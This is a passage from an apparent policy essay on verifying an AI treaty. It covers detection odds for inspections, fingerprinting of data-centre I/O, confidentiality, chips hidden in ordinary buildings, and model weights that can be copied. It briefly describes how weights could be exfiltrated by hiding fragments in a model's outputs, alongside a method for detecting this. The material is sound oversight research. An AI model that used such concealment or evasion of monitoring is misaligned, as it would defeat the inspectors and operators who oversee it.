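Records help even more when a breach is short. Suppose an operator runs a loop for one month and then deletes it. Without records, inspectors have to arrive during that month and find the loop running, so the chance of detection is 0.2 × 1/12 × 0.3, or 0.5%. If the operator must keep records for five years, any visit in that time could expose the breach, and the chance rises to 53% with the table's values.

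Such records must be hard to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors would hold the fingerprints. Inspectors could later ask for any item and check it against its fingerprint, which would reveal any alteration. An operator who had deleted the item could not produce it, and the agreement could treat that as a breach. If only one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

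The device would not record a loop that a customer ran on a computer elsewhere. The data centre's records would contain only the questions and answers. Questions that arrived every few seconds all night would look suspicious, but inspectors would need the customer's records to be sure.

The formula also depends on two assumptions that may fail. One is that an offender who escapes detection on one visit could still be caught on the next. Suppose instead that nine offenders in ten always hide the loop and one in ten never does. A visit still detects 10% of breaches on average, but the ten-year detection rate drops from 18% to 9%, and no number of visits could raise it above 10%.

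The other assumption is that inspectors choose sites at random. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers inspecting satellites in orbit for nuclear warheads without visiting the same satellite twice. Inspectors of AI sites could also visit every site once before returning to any. If they inspected one site in five each year, this would raise the chance of catching the robot arms within five years from 63% to 90%. However, an operator who had just been inspected would know the next visit was probably years away, so some visits should stay random.

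### Secrecy

The Soviet Union could accept inspection in Antarctica partly because it had little to hide at its stations. An inspector at an AI company would want to examine some of the company's most valuable property. The company may fear that rivals will copy its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and an army that uses a model may not want foreigners to learn what it asks.

Inspectors can check some things without seeing confidential details. A fingerprint confirms that a model has not changed but does not reveal its weights. Zhou describes a certificate that would let an operator prove that its tools meet a rule without disclosing the full list of tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen racks of chips, where inspectors would check only whether someone had tampered with the monitoring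 equipment. Replaying a secret model's answers is harder because it requires a computing centre that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list such centres among the things governments still have to build.

Verification depends partly on politics. Finke notes that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If they came to fear AI agents as much, they would probably tolerate more inspection. Until then, an agreement that depended on reading every developer's code might attract few signatures.

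An exemption has an advantage over a general ban here because nobody has to claim it. A company or army that refuses to open its system to inspectors can stay under the ordinary restriction. If that restriction is a cap on computing power, inspectors can check it mostly by counting chips and measuring electricity, without reading the code. This works well for civilian companies but less well for armed forces, which may also refuse to let foreigners count their chips.

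### Many more sites than in Antarctica

Antarctica has fewer than a hundred stations and about one inspection a year. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many places could hide AI chips in the United States alone. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered has 16 leading chips and uses about as much electricity as 20 households. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than that on average. Grid data would expose most clusters that had their own electricity meter, but one hidden behind a larger customer's meter might require a visit. Many of Parshall's scenarios require around 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency already carries out. An ordinary government could employ the many inspectors this would take.

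The list of exempt systems would be much shorter. If the exemption matters only for models above a computing cap, perhaps a few dozen sites would need it, and inspectors could visit each several times a year or stay there permanently. Operators would also have a reason to cooperate, because any that refused would lose the exemption.

Finding systems outside the list is a separate task. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They cite estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. New chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies can make them.

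None of this would cover an agent that runs on an office laptop and contacts a model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller uses would mean intruding on ordinary people's computers. Inspection could therefore hold a large developer to the terms of its exemption, but it could not count all the agents in use worldwide.

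### Copies that can be moved

An exempt model would be harder to inspect than an Antarctic station, which stays in one place, because the model can be copied. Its operator could pass every inspection at one site while somebody ran a copy as an agent in another country. Scher and Thiergart say monitoring deployed AI is difficult because inspectors have to know about every copy. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving the data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

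*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses one way that weights might leak, in which someone who controls the computers hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The method checks whether the declared model would have produced each answer, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The paper tests it on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models.

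A stolen copy would still need chips to run, so chip controls would help a little. But Scher and colleagues set their 16-chip limit mainly to prevent large-scale training. According to Parshall, their draft would let an unregistered cluster have up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, that is enough to hold a model with about a trillion parameters, which could be quite a powerful agent.

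Drafters could exempt a model only if its weights never leave inspected sites. This would prevent a developer from publishing an exempt model or giving a hospital its own copy, and would make some useful research harder. The condition would also come too late for models that companies have already published, which anyone with enough chips can run in a loop.
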